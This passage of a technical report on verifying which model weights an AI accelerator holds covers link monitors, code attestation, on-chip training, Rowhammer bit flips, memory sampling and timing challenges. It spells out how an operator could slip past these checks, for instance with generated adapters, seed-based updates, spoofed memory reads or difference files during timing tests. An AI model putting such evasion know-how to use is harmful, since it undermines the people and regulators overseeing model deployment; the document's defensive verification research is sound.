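A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2025) trained one to produce a LoRA adapter from a written description of a task in a single pass. After training on nine existing adapters, the hypernetwork could reproduce their performance and also produced working adapters for tasks it had not been trained on. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) used a document as the input instead, so that a model with the resulting adapter could answer questions about the document without reading it again.

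These experiments used small models, but *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Its hypernetwork reads the intermediate results the model produces while processing a document and turns them into an adapter. Longer documents get larger adapters, because each chunk of text adds 16 to the adapter's rank.

With such an adapter and no document in its prompt, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text at each step, compared with 63.4% without the adapter. This shows that a chip can generate effective new weights for a very large model from a short text. The result comes from a company's own preprint, and the test measures only how well the model reproduces documents of up to 4,096 tokens, which is far from showing that a document can give it dangerous new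 skills.

The base model and the hypernetwork have to cross the link once. If the hypernetwork then generated the worked example's 50 MB adapter from a 4,096-token document (about 16 KB), the adapter itself would never cross the link. The monitor would record only the document, which is roughly one three-thousandth the size of the adapter and would look like any other prompt.

The register can list the hypernetwork but not the weights it will produce. *MoEGen* (2026) describes a system that generates a new adapter for each input, so an adapter may exist for only one request. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor comments on an agent's work, and a hypernetwork uses the comments to update the agent's weights while the agent is working.

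One option is to register the base model and the hypernetwork together as one larger model that takes the text as input. An ordinary model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, and nobody expects a register to list prompts. On this view, the generated adapter is an intermediate result, and a customer who was promised the larger model has received it. The verifier only needs to know that both networks are approved.

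A regulator may be less satisfied. Testing the base model alone would reveal little about how it behaves with generated weights, so testers would have to try it with weights generated from many texts. Devine and colleagues also cite work in which adapters generated from skill documents outperformed the same documents in the prompt, so a text can have a stronger effect when it is turned into weights than when it is put in the prompt.

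Recomputing the adapter is possible but easy to get wrong. The verifier needs the text, both networks, the scale factor, and arithmetic that matches the chip's bit for bit. Devine and colleagues point out that their scale factor works differently from the usual LoRA convention, so the software that serves the model has to set it accordingly.

### Can the verifier approve the code as well?

The table sets out the cases for the 60 GB example model:

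| How the chip gets its weights | What crosses the link | What else the verifier must know | Does a register of derived forms work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless decompression | About 42 GB | The compression format | Yes |
| Conversion from 4-bit numbers | About 17 GB | The number format | Yes, if someone approves each converted copy |
| Decryption | 60 GB and small tags | The key and initialisation vectors | Only if the encrypted copy never changes |
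| LoRA adapter | 60 GB and 50 MB | The scale factor and the matrices it corrects | Yes, for adapters the operator declares |
| VeRA adapter | 60 GB and 1.6 MB | As for LoRA, plus the seed and generator | Yes, for adapters the operator declares |
| SeedLM at 4 bits | 15 GB | The generator | Yes, if someone approves each converted copy |
| Random initial weights | 32 bytes or nothing | The seed, generator and order of filling | No, but the verifier can regenerate them |
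| Generated adapter | 60 GB, the hypernetwork and 16 KB per document | The text and the exact arithmetic | Only for the hypernetwork |

Every "yes" assumes that the chip uses the data as the operator says. Developers sometimes average the weights of two related models to make a new one. If an operator did this on the chip with two registered models, both hashes would match, but the result would be a third model that nobody had approved.

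The natural reply is that a monitor could check the code too, since GPU programs, called kernels, cross the PCIe link alongside the weights. The monitor could hash them and compare the hashes with those of approved kernels. If a chip starts with empty memory, receives a registered model, and runs only an approved program that loads it and an approved program that serves it, the verifier knows x, c and s, and therefore knows W without inspecting it.

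Trusted execution environments already measure code in this way. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic attestation as:

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hardware signs the hash of the program together with a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen so that the operator can't reuse an old signature. The signature covers the code but not the data, which a link monitor records. If the signature and the monitor's record included the same nonce, the verifier could tell that they belonged to the same session.

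The approved list has to cover whole programs, including the order in which their kernels run and the memory addresses they use. Approving individual kernels isn't enough, because the matrix multiplications and additions that every language model needs can also merge an adapter into the weights. An ordinary copy kernel can also change the model, depending on where it writes.

Accelerators also run firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, which doesn't cross the host link during normal use. Many chips have Secure Boot, which accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access can sometimes defeat Secure Boot by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature.

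Approved lists also create extra work for honest operators. Their engineers keep writing faster kernels and may regard them as trade secrets. Some software generates kernels at run time for a particular chip and matrix size, so the bytes can change even when the source code hasn't. To avoid waiting for approval, operators would like the verifier to accept any code that a checker finds harmless.

No checker can decide for every program whether it leaves the weights unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. For any program P, one can write a kernel that runs P and then changes one weight. The kernel changes the weight only if P stops. A checker that always gave the right answer would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936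 that no algorithm can do that.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice, and Petrie and Aarne leave the question open. The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and time. A GPU has neither, so a checker could in principle go through every possible memory state, but 80 GB has about 2^(640 billion) of them, which is far too many to check. A more useful approach is to let the checker answer "don't know" and have the verifier accept only code that is simple enough to analyse. This would burden honest operators whose code is complicated.

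Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to keep the code simple enough. In the strictest, developers can use the chip only through a framework with a limited set of functions. If none of these functions can write to the weights after loading, the verifier doesn't need to analyse each developer's code. Developers would have to adapt their work to the framework, though. Building the framework from existing software such as PyTorch would save effort but could introduce security flaws, because that software wasn't designed for this purpose.

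A less strict option is to have the developer declare the computation as a graph of basic operations from an approved library. The library could be fairly small because accelerators do a limited range of mathematics. Declaring the whole graph in advance suits a dense model, which performs the same steps every time, but not a mixture-of-experts model, because the data determines some of the weights it uses.

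For those models, the developer could declare each operation as the chip performs it. This also avoids the problem with Rice's theorem, because the verifier examines what the program did in this run instead of predicting what it might do. The verifier must still either trust the chip to follow its kernels or recompute some of the results to check that it performed the declared operations. Petrie and Aarne consider dynamic logging the most valuable of these methods to develop, but say it needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

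The logs could be larger than the paper estimates. It assumes 10 kernels a second at 1 KB each, or 10 KB/s per chip and 1 GB/s for 100,000 chips. But a chip that runs the example model 50 times a second processes 3,200 layers a second. Even at one kernel per layer, the log would grow by 3.2 MB/s per chip, or 320 GB/s for 100,000 chips. Recording each pass through the model as one entry would cut this to 50 KB/s per chip, provided that each pass repeats a sequence the verifier already knows.

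Petrie and Aarne also propose having a language model read the kernel logs on a local machine, so that the developer's code stays on site. The model could miss forbidden code and raise false alarms, and an operator with access to it could keep rewriting forbidden code until it passed. As with Cankaya's taps, the chance of a later recheck with better software would still deter an operator who wants to avoid getting caught.

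Approving code is most practical for a provider that serves a few models with the same software for weeks at a time. A research cluster may run new kernels every hour, and much of its work is meant to change the weights.

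## Can the weights change after they have been loaded?

The weights can change after they have been loaded, because HBM is ordinary writable memory and any program that can write to their addresses can change them. If the verifier has a matching hash and approved code at 9:00, it knows exactly which weights are in HBM at that time. By 11:00 the chip may hold a different model, even if nothing as large as a model has crossed the link since.

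Many changes are routine, since training a model on the chip rewrites its weights at every step. Others are deliberate, as when an operator trains away a model's safeguards, or accidental, as when a memory fault flips a bit. The monitor computed its hash before any of these changes, so its record of the load stays the same.

### Time of check and time of use

Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) describes it for small microcontrollers, such as those in energy sensors. The verifier sends a challenge, and the device returns an authenticated hash of its program memory. The hash shows what the memory held at that moment, but not at any other time. An attacker could make a city's sensors report false readings all month and restore the proper software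 just before the monthly check. Checking at unpredictable times may not help, because malicious software can erase itself when it detects the request.

The proposed remedy is a small circuit that records when the program memory last changed. The device includes this record in its authenticated answer, so the verifier learns how long the memory has been unchanged. The device also usually no longer needs to hash all its memory at each check.

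A similar record would suit a chip that only serves a model, because such a chip should write its weights only once, at loading. But those microcontrollers have about 64 KB of addressable memory, while an accelerator has many gigabytes and constantly writes intermediate results to it. The circuit would have to be built into the accelerator's memory controller and identify which addresses hold weights. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a hardware change to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. The record would also miss an adapter or a modified second copy stored at other addresses.

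Trusted execution environments have the same gap, because a program keeps accepting input after its launch measurement, and a malicious input can corrupt its memory. Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *EXIA*, extend attestation to everything that enters the program from outside. A more privileged piece of software hashes each input before the program can use it and adds the result to a chain:

new value = h(old value, hash of the input)

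A user who knows what they sent can compute the same chain. Huang and colleagues prove that if the starting state and the final value both match, the user can trust the state the program has reached. The proof assumes that the processor and the software doing the hashing work correctly. The method also requires the verifier to know all the inputs.

Training meets that condition when the dataset is public. Huang and colleagues trained a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found that the chain slowed training by only 0.47%. Training does a lot of computation on each byte of input, so even slow hashing can keep up. In their version for AMD processors, hashing takes 1.51 milliseconds per 4 KB, or about 2.7 MB/s. At that speed, the 60 GB example model would take six hours to hash, but 400 MB of training text would take two and a half minutes.

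Both of their prototypes run on CPUs, and they protect a user whose program runs on someone else's machine. In the weight-checking problem, the operator chooses the inputs and may want to keep them secret. A link monitor could still hash them in a chain, which would commit the operator to one sequence of inputs. An isolated computer could check that sequence later, much as in Cankaya's cluster system.

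### A training run on one chip

In ordinary training, the chip runs the model on a batch of text and measures how badly the model predicts each next token. It then computes the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly. Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square.

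This takes much more memory than serving the model. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, counts 16 bytes per parameter for Adam with a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks the total down, and for a model with 4 billion parameters it comes to 64 GB:

| What the chip stores | Bytes per parameter | 4 billion parameters |
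|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 8 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 8 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 16 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 64 GB |

An H100 with 80 GB would have 16 GB left for the intermediate results of each batch, which may be too little without measures to save memory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao et al., 2023) reports that the largest model that could be trained with Adam on an 80 GB A100 had 2.7 billion parameters.

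The 16 bytes are also a convention. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) counts 20 because it includes 32-bit gradients, while *M+Adam* (2026) lists low-precision variants that need 8 to 10. The example could therefore take 32 to 80 GB, not counting intermediate results. A Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB, enough for any amount in that range.

The time depends on the amount of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to compute the gradient. For 100 million tokens, this gives:

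6 × 4 billion × 100 million = 2.4 × 10^18 operations

If the chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, the run takes 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. At 4 bytes per token, the text comes to 400 MB, or 67 KB/s if spread evenly over the run. The weights take up 8 GB. A chip that serves users at the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 prompt tokens a second, takes in 400 MB every 17 minutes, so the amount of incoming data would not reveal the training.

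A run of this size can fine-tune an existing model, but it is far too small to train a capable one from scratch. At the same speed, 4 trillion tokens would take the chip more than seven years. Larger models also need more chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter example model would need 480 GB, filling six H100s and leaving no room for intermediate results.

Reinforcement learning needs even less text from outside, because the model writes most of its own. The model answers a question, a scoring rule gives the answer a reward, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, call reinforcement learning the predominant way to fine-tune language models. Its two main methods are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually uses a second model to help judge the answers, and Group Relative Policy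 Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question.

Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A short program can generate these puzzles and check the answers. If that program ran on the accelerator, the weights could keep changing for hours with almost no incoming data. Training on tasks that need human judgement or outside tools would still bring in scores or other results over the host link.

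### Updates rebuilt from a seed

Some training methods do without the gradient and most of its memory. Malladi and colleagues call theirs MeZO, for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser. At each step, a seed generates one random number z for every weight. The software adds a small multiple ε of these numbers to the weights and measures the model's error. It then subtracts the same multiple from the original weights and measures the error again. The difference shows whether to move along z or against it, and how far:

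g = (error after adding − error after subtracting) / 2ε

new weight = old weight − η × g × z

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose two weights are 3 and 5, with z values of 1 and −1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01. If the error is 2.0 at (3.1, 4.9) and 2.2 at (2.9, 5.1), then g is −1 and the new weights are 3.01 and 4.99, which are slightly closer to the pair with the smaller error.

Because the chip stores only the seed, not z, MeZO takes about as much memory as running the model. Malladi and colleagues could fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB A100. One H100 would therefore be enough to train the 60 GB example model with MeZO, while training it with Adam takes at least six.

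MeZO takes far more steps than Adam. On a model with 13 billion parameters, Malladi and colleagues ran MeZO for 20,000 steps and Adam for 625. MeZO came within 1% of Adam or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks. Each step is quick, and for a 30-billion-parameter model their implementation needed half as many GPU-hours as Adam.

The result also takes very little data to describe, which is the bigger problem for a verifier. Anyone who has the original weights can replay the whole run from the seed and the value of g at each step, without the training data. For a 66-billion-parameter model, Malladi and colleagues put this record at 20,000 two-byte numbers plus the seed, or about 40 KB, and compare it with a 38 MB LoRA adapter. The record is about the size of a 10,000-token prompt, but it can change every weight in the model.

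Evolution strategies work similarly but try many random changes per step and give more weight to those that score well. Qiu and colleagues used them to fine-tune all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion, trying only 30 random changes per step. On Countdown, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, while PPO reached 55.1% and GRPO at most 54.2%. These results cover only one kind of puzzle and come from the method's developers. Qiu and colleagues consider MeZO no better than other baselines.

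Their software is also an extreme example of the TOCTOU problem. It adds random noise to the weights in memory, scores the altered model, and subtracts the same noise to restore the original, so the memory alternates between the original model and altered ones throughout each step. Even the restored weights may not match the registered hash, because adding and subtracting in low precision can leave small rounding errors.

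Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues made the method much faster in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) by building each random change from two thin matrices, as in LoRA. Their system, EGGROLL, reaches up to 91% of the speed of only running the model on large batches, and it can train directly in the number format used for serving. They report results competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also trained a language model with an unusual recurrent design from scratch using only integers, and found that training from scratch requires trying a very large number of changes at each step. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), even rank-one matrices, the thinnest possible, work well for fine-tuning.

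An update can also be confined to a small part of the model. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) applied MeZO to a single layer of Mistral-7B and raised its average score on four tasks from 51.71 to 70.05, compared with 69.29 from changing the whole model. If someone later hashed every block of such a model, most of the hashes would still match the register.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that these methods can make a model lose abilities. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns fine-tuning for a particular task, in which the model mainly has to use what it already knows. It is unclear how much new ability a model can gain this way, but removing a safeguard might not require any.

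### Direct edits and memory faults

An operator whose software can write to HBM can also change weights directly, without any training on the chip. The operator can do this with the difference files described earlier, which are as easy to send hours after the load as during it. The hard part is knowing which weights to change, which usually requires training a modified model elsewhere and comparing it with the original.

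Changing a single bit of the weights can be enough if the attacker only wants to break the model. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed this on an NVIDIA A6000 using an attack called Rowhammer. Memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. When a program activates one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows, and a bit there may flip even though the attacker never writes to that row.

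Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits and used four of the flips against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The effect depended on the bit's position in the number. In this format, setting the highest exponent bit multiplies a weight by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768, while setting the lowest bit turns 0.5 into about 0.5005. The models' original accuracy ranged from 57% to 80%, and one flip in the highest exponent bit cut it to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Flips in the mantissa, the bits that store the number's digits, made almost no difference.

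The attack assumes that the attacker shares the GPU with the victim, so it is more useful to a malicious customer than to an operator, who has easier ways to change the weights. It also requires error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC, which is optional on the A6000, stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, which uses HBM. They can't say exactly why, but they note that the HBM in the A100 and H100 has built-in ECC, which can hide single flips. Several flips in the same piece of data could still get past ECC.

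*GPUThor* (2026) summarises three newer attacks that used bit flips to gain control over more of the system, which could presumably let an attacker overwrite weights at will. ECC had been enough to stop all published attacks on GPUs until *GPUThor*, which presents a new hammering pattern aimed at GPUs with ECC switched on.

Bits also flip without any attacker, because of radiation or failing hardware. A verifier who later hashed the memory would find a mismatch in one block and could reasonably suspect a fault. Full training would change nearly every block, but a small edit is harder to tell from a fault. Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which bit flips gave a model a hidden backdoor. It would therefore be safer to have the operator reload the affected block than to ignore the mismatch.

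### What still has to cross the link

A monitor can't see the weights change inside the chip, but most changes require something to come in, and saving the result requires something to go out. The table uses the 4-billion-parameter example, except for the seed-based update, where the figures come from Malladi and colleagues' larger model:

| Change | Usual reason | What has to enter | What has to leave to save the result |
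|---|---|---|---|
| Training with Adam | Routine or deliberate | About 400 MB of text | 8 GB of weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Routine or deliberate | Questions, and sometimes scores | 8 GB of weights |
| Seed-based update | Routine or deliberate | Text or questions, or 40 KB to replay an earlier run | 40 KB |
| Direct edit | Deliberate | The new values and their positions | Nothing, if the operator kept the edit file |
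| Memory fault | Accident, or attack by another user | Nothing for an accident, a program for an attack | Nothing |

Training on several chips produces the clearest signal. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds the whole model, processes its own share of the text, and then averages its gradients with those of the others. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the amount of data each chip sends, and also receives, with the usual ring method:

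2 × (N − 1) / N × size of the gradients

With eight chips and 8 GB of gradients, each chip sends 14 GB per update. If each update uses 500,000 tokens, the 100 million tokens take 200 updates, and each chip sends 2.8 TB in total, 7,000 times the size of the training text. Unlike a chip's traffic with its users, this traffic also comes in regular bursts and is about equal in both directions.

If all eight GPUs are in one server, however, the gradients normally bypass PCIe and travel over NVLink. Only a run across several servers would have to send them through the network cards. The absence of such traffic also doesn't rule out training, because developers who train only an adapter exchange gradients just for the adapter, and those who use evolution strategies exchange none.

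In EGGROLL, each worker knows the others' seeds, so the workers share only their scores and reconstruct the rest. With 30 random changes per step, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the seeds and scores for one update would fit in 240 bytes at 4 bytes each. *SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) uses seeds to fine-tune billion-parameter models across many machines with extremely small messages. In *DART-ES* (2026), a refinement of Qiu and colleagues' method, workers also return only average scores. Most large training runs still use gradients, so a monitor that looks for gradient traffic would probably catch most of them today, but it might become less useful if these methods spread.

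Outgoing weights are easier to notice than incoming text because a chip that serves users sends out very little data. At 2,000 tokens a second, the rate used earlier for the worst-case leak, its answers amount to about 8 KB/s. Sending 8 GB of answers would take more than 11 days, but an 8 GB model can leave over the H100's link in an eighth of a second. A developer who wants to resume training later would also save the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages, which add another 48 GB.

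The monitor can hash this outgoing data the same way it hashes a load. If the hash is in the register, an unchanged copy of a registered model has left the chip, and the model's owner might want to know in case it was stolen. The hash of a changed model won't match any entry in the register, but neither will the hashes of other large transfers, such as intermediate results that a server moves to host memory. A mismatch therefore only gives the verifier a reason to ask what the data was.

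The record becomes more useful when the same data is loaded again later. Suppose a chip loads registered model M at 9:00 and sends out 8 GB with an unknown hash at 10:45. If another chip loads data with that hash the next day, the verifier can trace it to the first chip and ask for the training records. A developer could also register each saved version as it leaves the chip, which would make routine training easy to follow. Both uses work only if the software saves and loads the weights in the same layout or the monitors hash them tile by tile.

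Smaller files are harder to catch. At 8 KB/s, answers add up to the size of a 50 MB adapter in less than two hours, and to the size of a MeZO run's 40 KB record in about five seconds. A developer could still declare and register such files, but a monitor would be unlikely to notice an undeclared one by its size.

Hashing outgoing data does not detect a changed model that stays in HBM. The model can answer prompts from there, and its answers leave the chip as text, just as the registered model's would. An operator who wants only those answers does not need to save the weights. Switching the chip off would erase them, so a verifier could require regular restarts, each followed by a monitored load. But with one restart a day, the operator would still have more than 22 hours to use the changed model after the 100-minute training run.

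## Can a verifier check what is in the chip's memory later?

A link monitor's hash shows what entered the chip at 9:00. To support a claim that the registered model is still in memory at 11:00, something has to read the weights in HBM and compare them with that model. The comparison is easy, but it is harder to find a way to read the weights that the verifier can trust, because on an ordinary server the operator controls most of the hardware and software that can reach HBM.

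The verifier could rely on a trusted program or trusted firmware to hash the weights, or use a separate device to read HBM. It could also trust none of these and measure how quickly the chip responds to challenges about its memory.

### Hashing by a trusted program

At the 89 GB/s inferred earlier from Gan and Ghodsi's tests, a GPU can hash the 60 GB example model in its own memory in about 0.7 seconds, so a check every ten minutes would use about 0.1% of the chip's time. But an operator who has replaced the weights can also replace the hashing program with one that returns the registered hash from a file, so the hash is useful only if the verifier knows which program produced it.

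A vendor's GPU attestation provides part of that knowledge. It typically shows that the chip is genuine and runs firmware that the manufacturer signed. It doesn't normally cover the weights, which the operator loads after the chip has started. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) compares the security features of confidential accelerators. For NVIDIA's H100 it lists a hardware root of trust (a protected key that identifies the chip), secure boot and remote attestation, but no attestation of the tasks that make up a model. An H100 could therefore give a valid attestation report whatever model it holds.

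Duddu and He add the missing measurement in their Trusted Model Environment, which runs language models on an H100 in confidential mode. At startup, a program inside the TEE computes a single SHA-256 hash over the weights of the base model and its adapter. The TEE then signs this hash with the verifier's nonce, just as it signs the hash of its code.

The verifier checks the signature against Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates and compares the hash with the register. Measuring the model took about 58 seconds for Ministral-8B, 59 for OLMo-2-7B and 65 for gemma-2-9b. If these models use 2 bytes per weight, the program hashes about 0.25 GB/s and would need about four minutes for the example model. Duddu and He hash the model once and reuse the result for every answer, so the delay matters little to them.

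After startup, the verifier relies on the attested program not to change the weights. Duddu and He hash the weights in Python, where SHA-256 normally runs on the CPU, so the hash probably covers a copy in the virtual machine's memory and not the one in HBM. If so, the verifier would also have to trust the software that copies the weights to the GPU.

Everyone involved must also trust Intel and NVIDIA, and the operator has physical access to the machine. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's trusted environments, and NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the scope of its confidential mode (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*).

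Dhar and colleagues take a different approach with their system, Ascend-CC, which prevents later changes instead of looking for them. They built it for Huawei's Ascend 910A, an accelerator with 32 GB of HBM, by modifying its firmware and software. The host needs no TEE because the system trusts only the accelerator. It works as follows:

1. The model's provider encrypts the weights and the programs that compute with them, and adds message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a checksum that only someone with the secret key can produce or check.
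2. The host copies the encrypted model into HBM and sends the chip a list of tasks.
3. When the host gives the command to run the model, the firmware removes the host's access to the memory that holds it.
4. The chip checks that the tasks point to the right programs in the right order, checks the MACs, and decrypts the weights in place.

The firmware has to lock the memory before it checks the weights. Otherwise the host could change them between the check and the lock, which is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem again. The memory then stays locked until the host unloads the model or an interrupt occurs. One check can therefore support the claim that the weights stayed in memory for the whole session, provided that the firmware works as described and none of the approved tasks changes the weights.

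Dhar and colleagues report that Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters generally ran less than 0.1% slower. They also found no measurable difference in loading time. This is a little surprising, because their fastest decryption rate was 6.1 GB/s, so decrypting the 16 GB of Llama 3 8B should have added at least 2.6 seconds to a load of about 26 seconds. Even so, an operator who loads a model once a day would hardly notice that delay.

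As with Graphcore's authentication tags, the bigger limitation is that a MAC shows only that the weights came from someone with the key. A developer that operates its own chips can make a valid MAC for any model. Customers learn even less about the weights, because the code the provider sends them covers only the programs and their order. To support a check against a register, the firmware would have to hash the decrypted weights and sign the result. This seems a modest addition, since the chip already processes every byte to decrypt it.

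### Reading HBM from another device

NVIDIA allows other companies' devices to read HBM by direct memory access. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor in a spare PCIe slot could do this. Each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight slots for drives, and operators may not use all of them. The processor could also replace the network card, which can already read HBM.

To check a model, the device would request the addresses that hold the weights, hash the returned data and compare the hashes with the register. The operator would have to supply a manifest of these addresses, just as it would for a load. Reading the whole model over PCIe would take about as long as loading it. The verifier would have to trust the reading device and every component between it and the memory.

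Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to spoof the reads, because the reads pass through several components. For example, the operator's driver maps the addresses the device requests to locations in memory. If the driver mapped those addresses to a clean copy elsewhere, the device would read 60 GB of correct weights while the chip computed with different ones. Petrie and Aarne also considered using the server's management module to read the memory. That module is easy to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, so its readings may be easier to spoof.

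NVIDIA's current version of confidential computing blocks direct memory access by third-party devices, so the operator has to choose between protecting the chip's memory and letting an outside device read it. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to change this anyway so that confidential workloads can run efficiently across several servers.

A device inside the memory package could read the memory without the long path over PCIe. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie) proposes placing an open-source chiplet (a small chip that shares a package with others) beneath each stack of HBM. The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly and could attest to snapshots of the memory. Its position would also make it hard to tamper with. But chip makers would have to build it into new accelerators, so it would not help with the chips already in data centres.

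### How many blocks to check

A device that shares the link with other traffic may not have time to read the whole model. It can check random blocks instead. If a fraction f of the blocks differs from the registered model, the probability that n random checks find at least one difference is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Each check misses the change with probability 1 − f, and all n checks have to miss it for the operator to escape.

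| Blocks that differ | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

A verifier that makes 300 checks would almost certainly miss a change to 0.001% of the blocks. The example model has 7.3 million blocks of 8,192 bytes, of which 73 would differ. To find at least one of them with 95% probability, the verifier would need 300,000 checks, which would read about 2.5 GB, or 4% of the model.

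With 1 MB blocks, a change this small is harder to find by sampling. The model has only 60,000 of these blocks, so a single changed block is 0.0017% of the total. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to check 57,000 different blocks, which saves little work over hashing everything.

The fraction of weights that changed can be very different from the fraction of blocks that did. Suppose an operator changes 300,000 of the 30 billion weights, which is also 0.001%. If the changed weights are scattered at random, each 1 MB block contains about five of them, and nearly every block fails the check. If they are adjacent, they take up 600 KB and can fit in one block. An operator who knows the block boundaries would therefore prefer to change weights in one place, as the single-layer training method described earlier does.

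Repeated checks help if the change stays in memory. At 300 checks an hour, the verifier would reach 300,000 checks in about six weeks. An operator who needs the altered model for only an afternoon would probably not be caught.

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses random sampling to protect language models on phones and similar devices. A device maker may worry that a reseller will replace its model with an unauthorised one. Before shipping the device, the maker adjusts the weights to give each layer a watermark, so that the layer's output contains a signature when it receives a secret input. During use, a TEE picks some layers at random, copies them into protected memory and tests their signatures. If any signature is wrong, the device resets.

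Suppose a model has 32 layers, the reseller has changed one, and each check samples four. A single check misses the changed layer with probability 28/32, or 87.5%. The chance that 23 checks all miss it is below 5%. With one check every 50 tokens, the shortest interval Zhang and colleagues suggest, 23 checks take 1,150 tokens.

The TEE also stops the model if the layers do not arrive within a time limit. This prevents the device from ignoring the request, but it does not show where the layers were stored. A watermark is weaker evidence than a hash, because a slightly altered layer might still produce the right signature. Because watermarking changes the weights, the register would need the hash of the watermarked copy.

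### Timing the response

The H100 can read its own HBM much faster than any other memory it can reach:

| Where the 60 GB are stored | Time for the chip to read them once |
|---|---|
| Its own HBM | 0.02 s |
| Another GPU's HBM, over NVLink | 0.13 s |
| Host memory, over PCIe | 0.94 s |

A verifier can test whether the weights are in the chip's memory (HBM) by timing a hash, without trusting any program on the machine. It sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip hashes this number together with the weights. The random number stops the operator from preparing the hash in advance. An isolated computer that has the registered weights computes the same hash, and the verifier compares the two. If the chip returns the correct hash sooner than the weights could have arrived from elsewhere, the weights were probably already in HBM.

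This check works only if memory speed determines how long the calculation takes. A chip that hashes 89 GB/s would be slower than NVLink, which delivers about 450 GB/s, so it could fetch the weights from a neighbouring GPU while hashing them and finish at almost the same time as a chip that held them in its own memory.

Monfared and colleagues based their test on memory speed. They filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, because it can't be compressed, then had the GPU compute hashes that required reading scattered parts of it. In 550 measurements, the GPU took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than when it was in HBM. In the remote tests, the network delay was about 25 milliseconds and varied by about 1 millisecond, far too little to hide the difference.

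The challenges came at random times, with up to two minutes between them, so the operator couldn't move the data out and bring it back just before a check. The test used very little extra power and barely slowed the language models running at the same time. But it occupied 60 GB of memory that the operator could otherwise have used.

Monfared and colleagues also ran models of different sizes next to the random data. Their GPU had 96 GB of memory, and the random data took up 60 GB. A 48 GB model didn't fit in the remaining 36 GB, so part of the data moved to host memory and the responses became visibly slower. A 9 GB model did fit, so it didn't force any of the data out.

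They call these measurements heuristic indicators, not proof, and don't give rates of false alarms or missed violations, which a verifier would need before using the test on a large fleet. Small removals would also be hard to detect, because fetching 0.1% of the example model (60 MB) from host memory takes about 0.9 milliseconds, similar to the variation in network delay.

A fast response can also come from a different GPU. If another H100 holds the registered weights, it can compute the hash and send back only 32 bytes. No weights have to move, so the 0.13 seconds in the table don't apply. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on small rounding differences between types of GPU, which would reveal an answer from a different type. They accept answers from identical GPUs, but a verifier checking one particular chip can't do that. It would have to challenge every GPU in the cluster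 at the same moment, so that each needed its own memory to respond in time.

A verifier could also mistake recomputed data for stored data. Unlike random data, weights can be compressed. The DFloat11 format described earlier shrinks the example model to about 42 GB, so an operator could store it compressed, unpack it during each challenge and use the freed 18 GB for something else. To detect this, the verifier would have to set a time limit too short for unpacking.

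An operator who has edited the model can evade the check even more easily by saving the original values of the changed weights in a difference file. During a challenge, the software hashes the altered model but substitutes the saved values for the changed weights, so the response is correct and only slightly late.

### Timing the program itself

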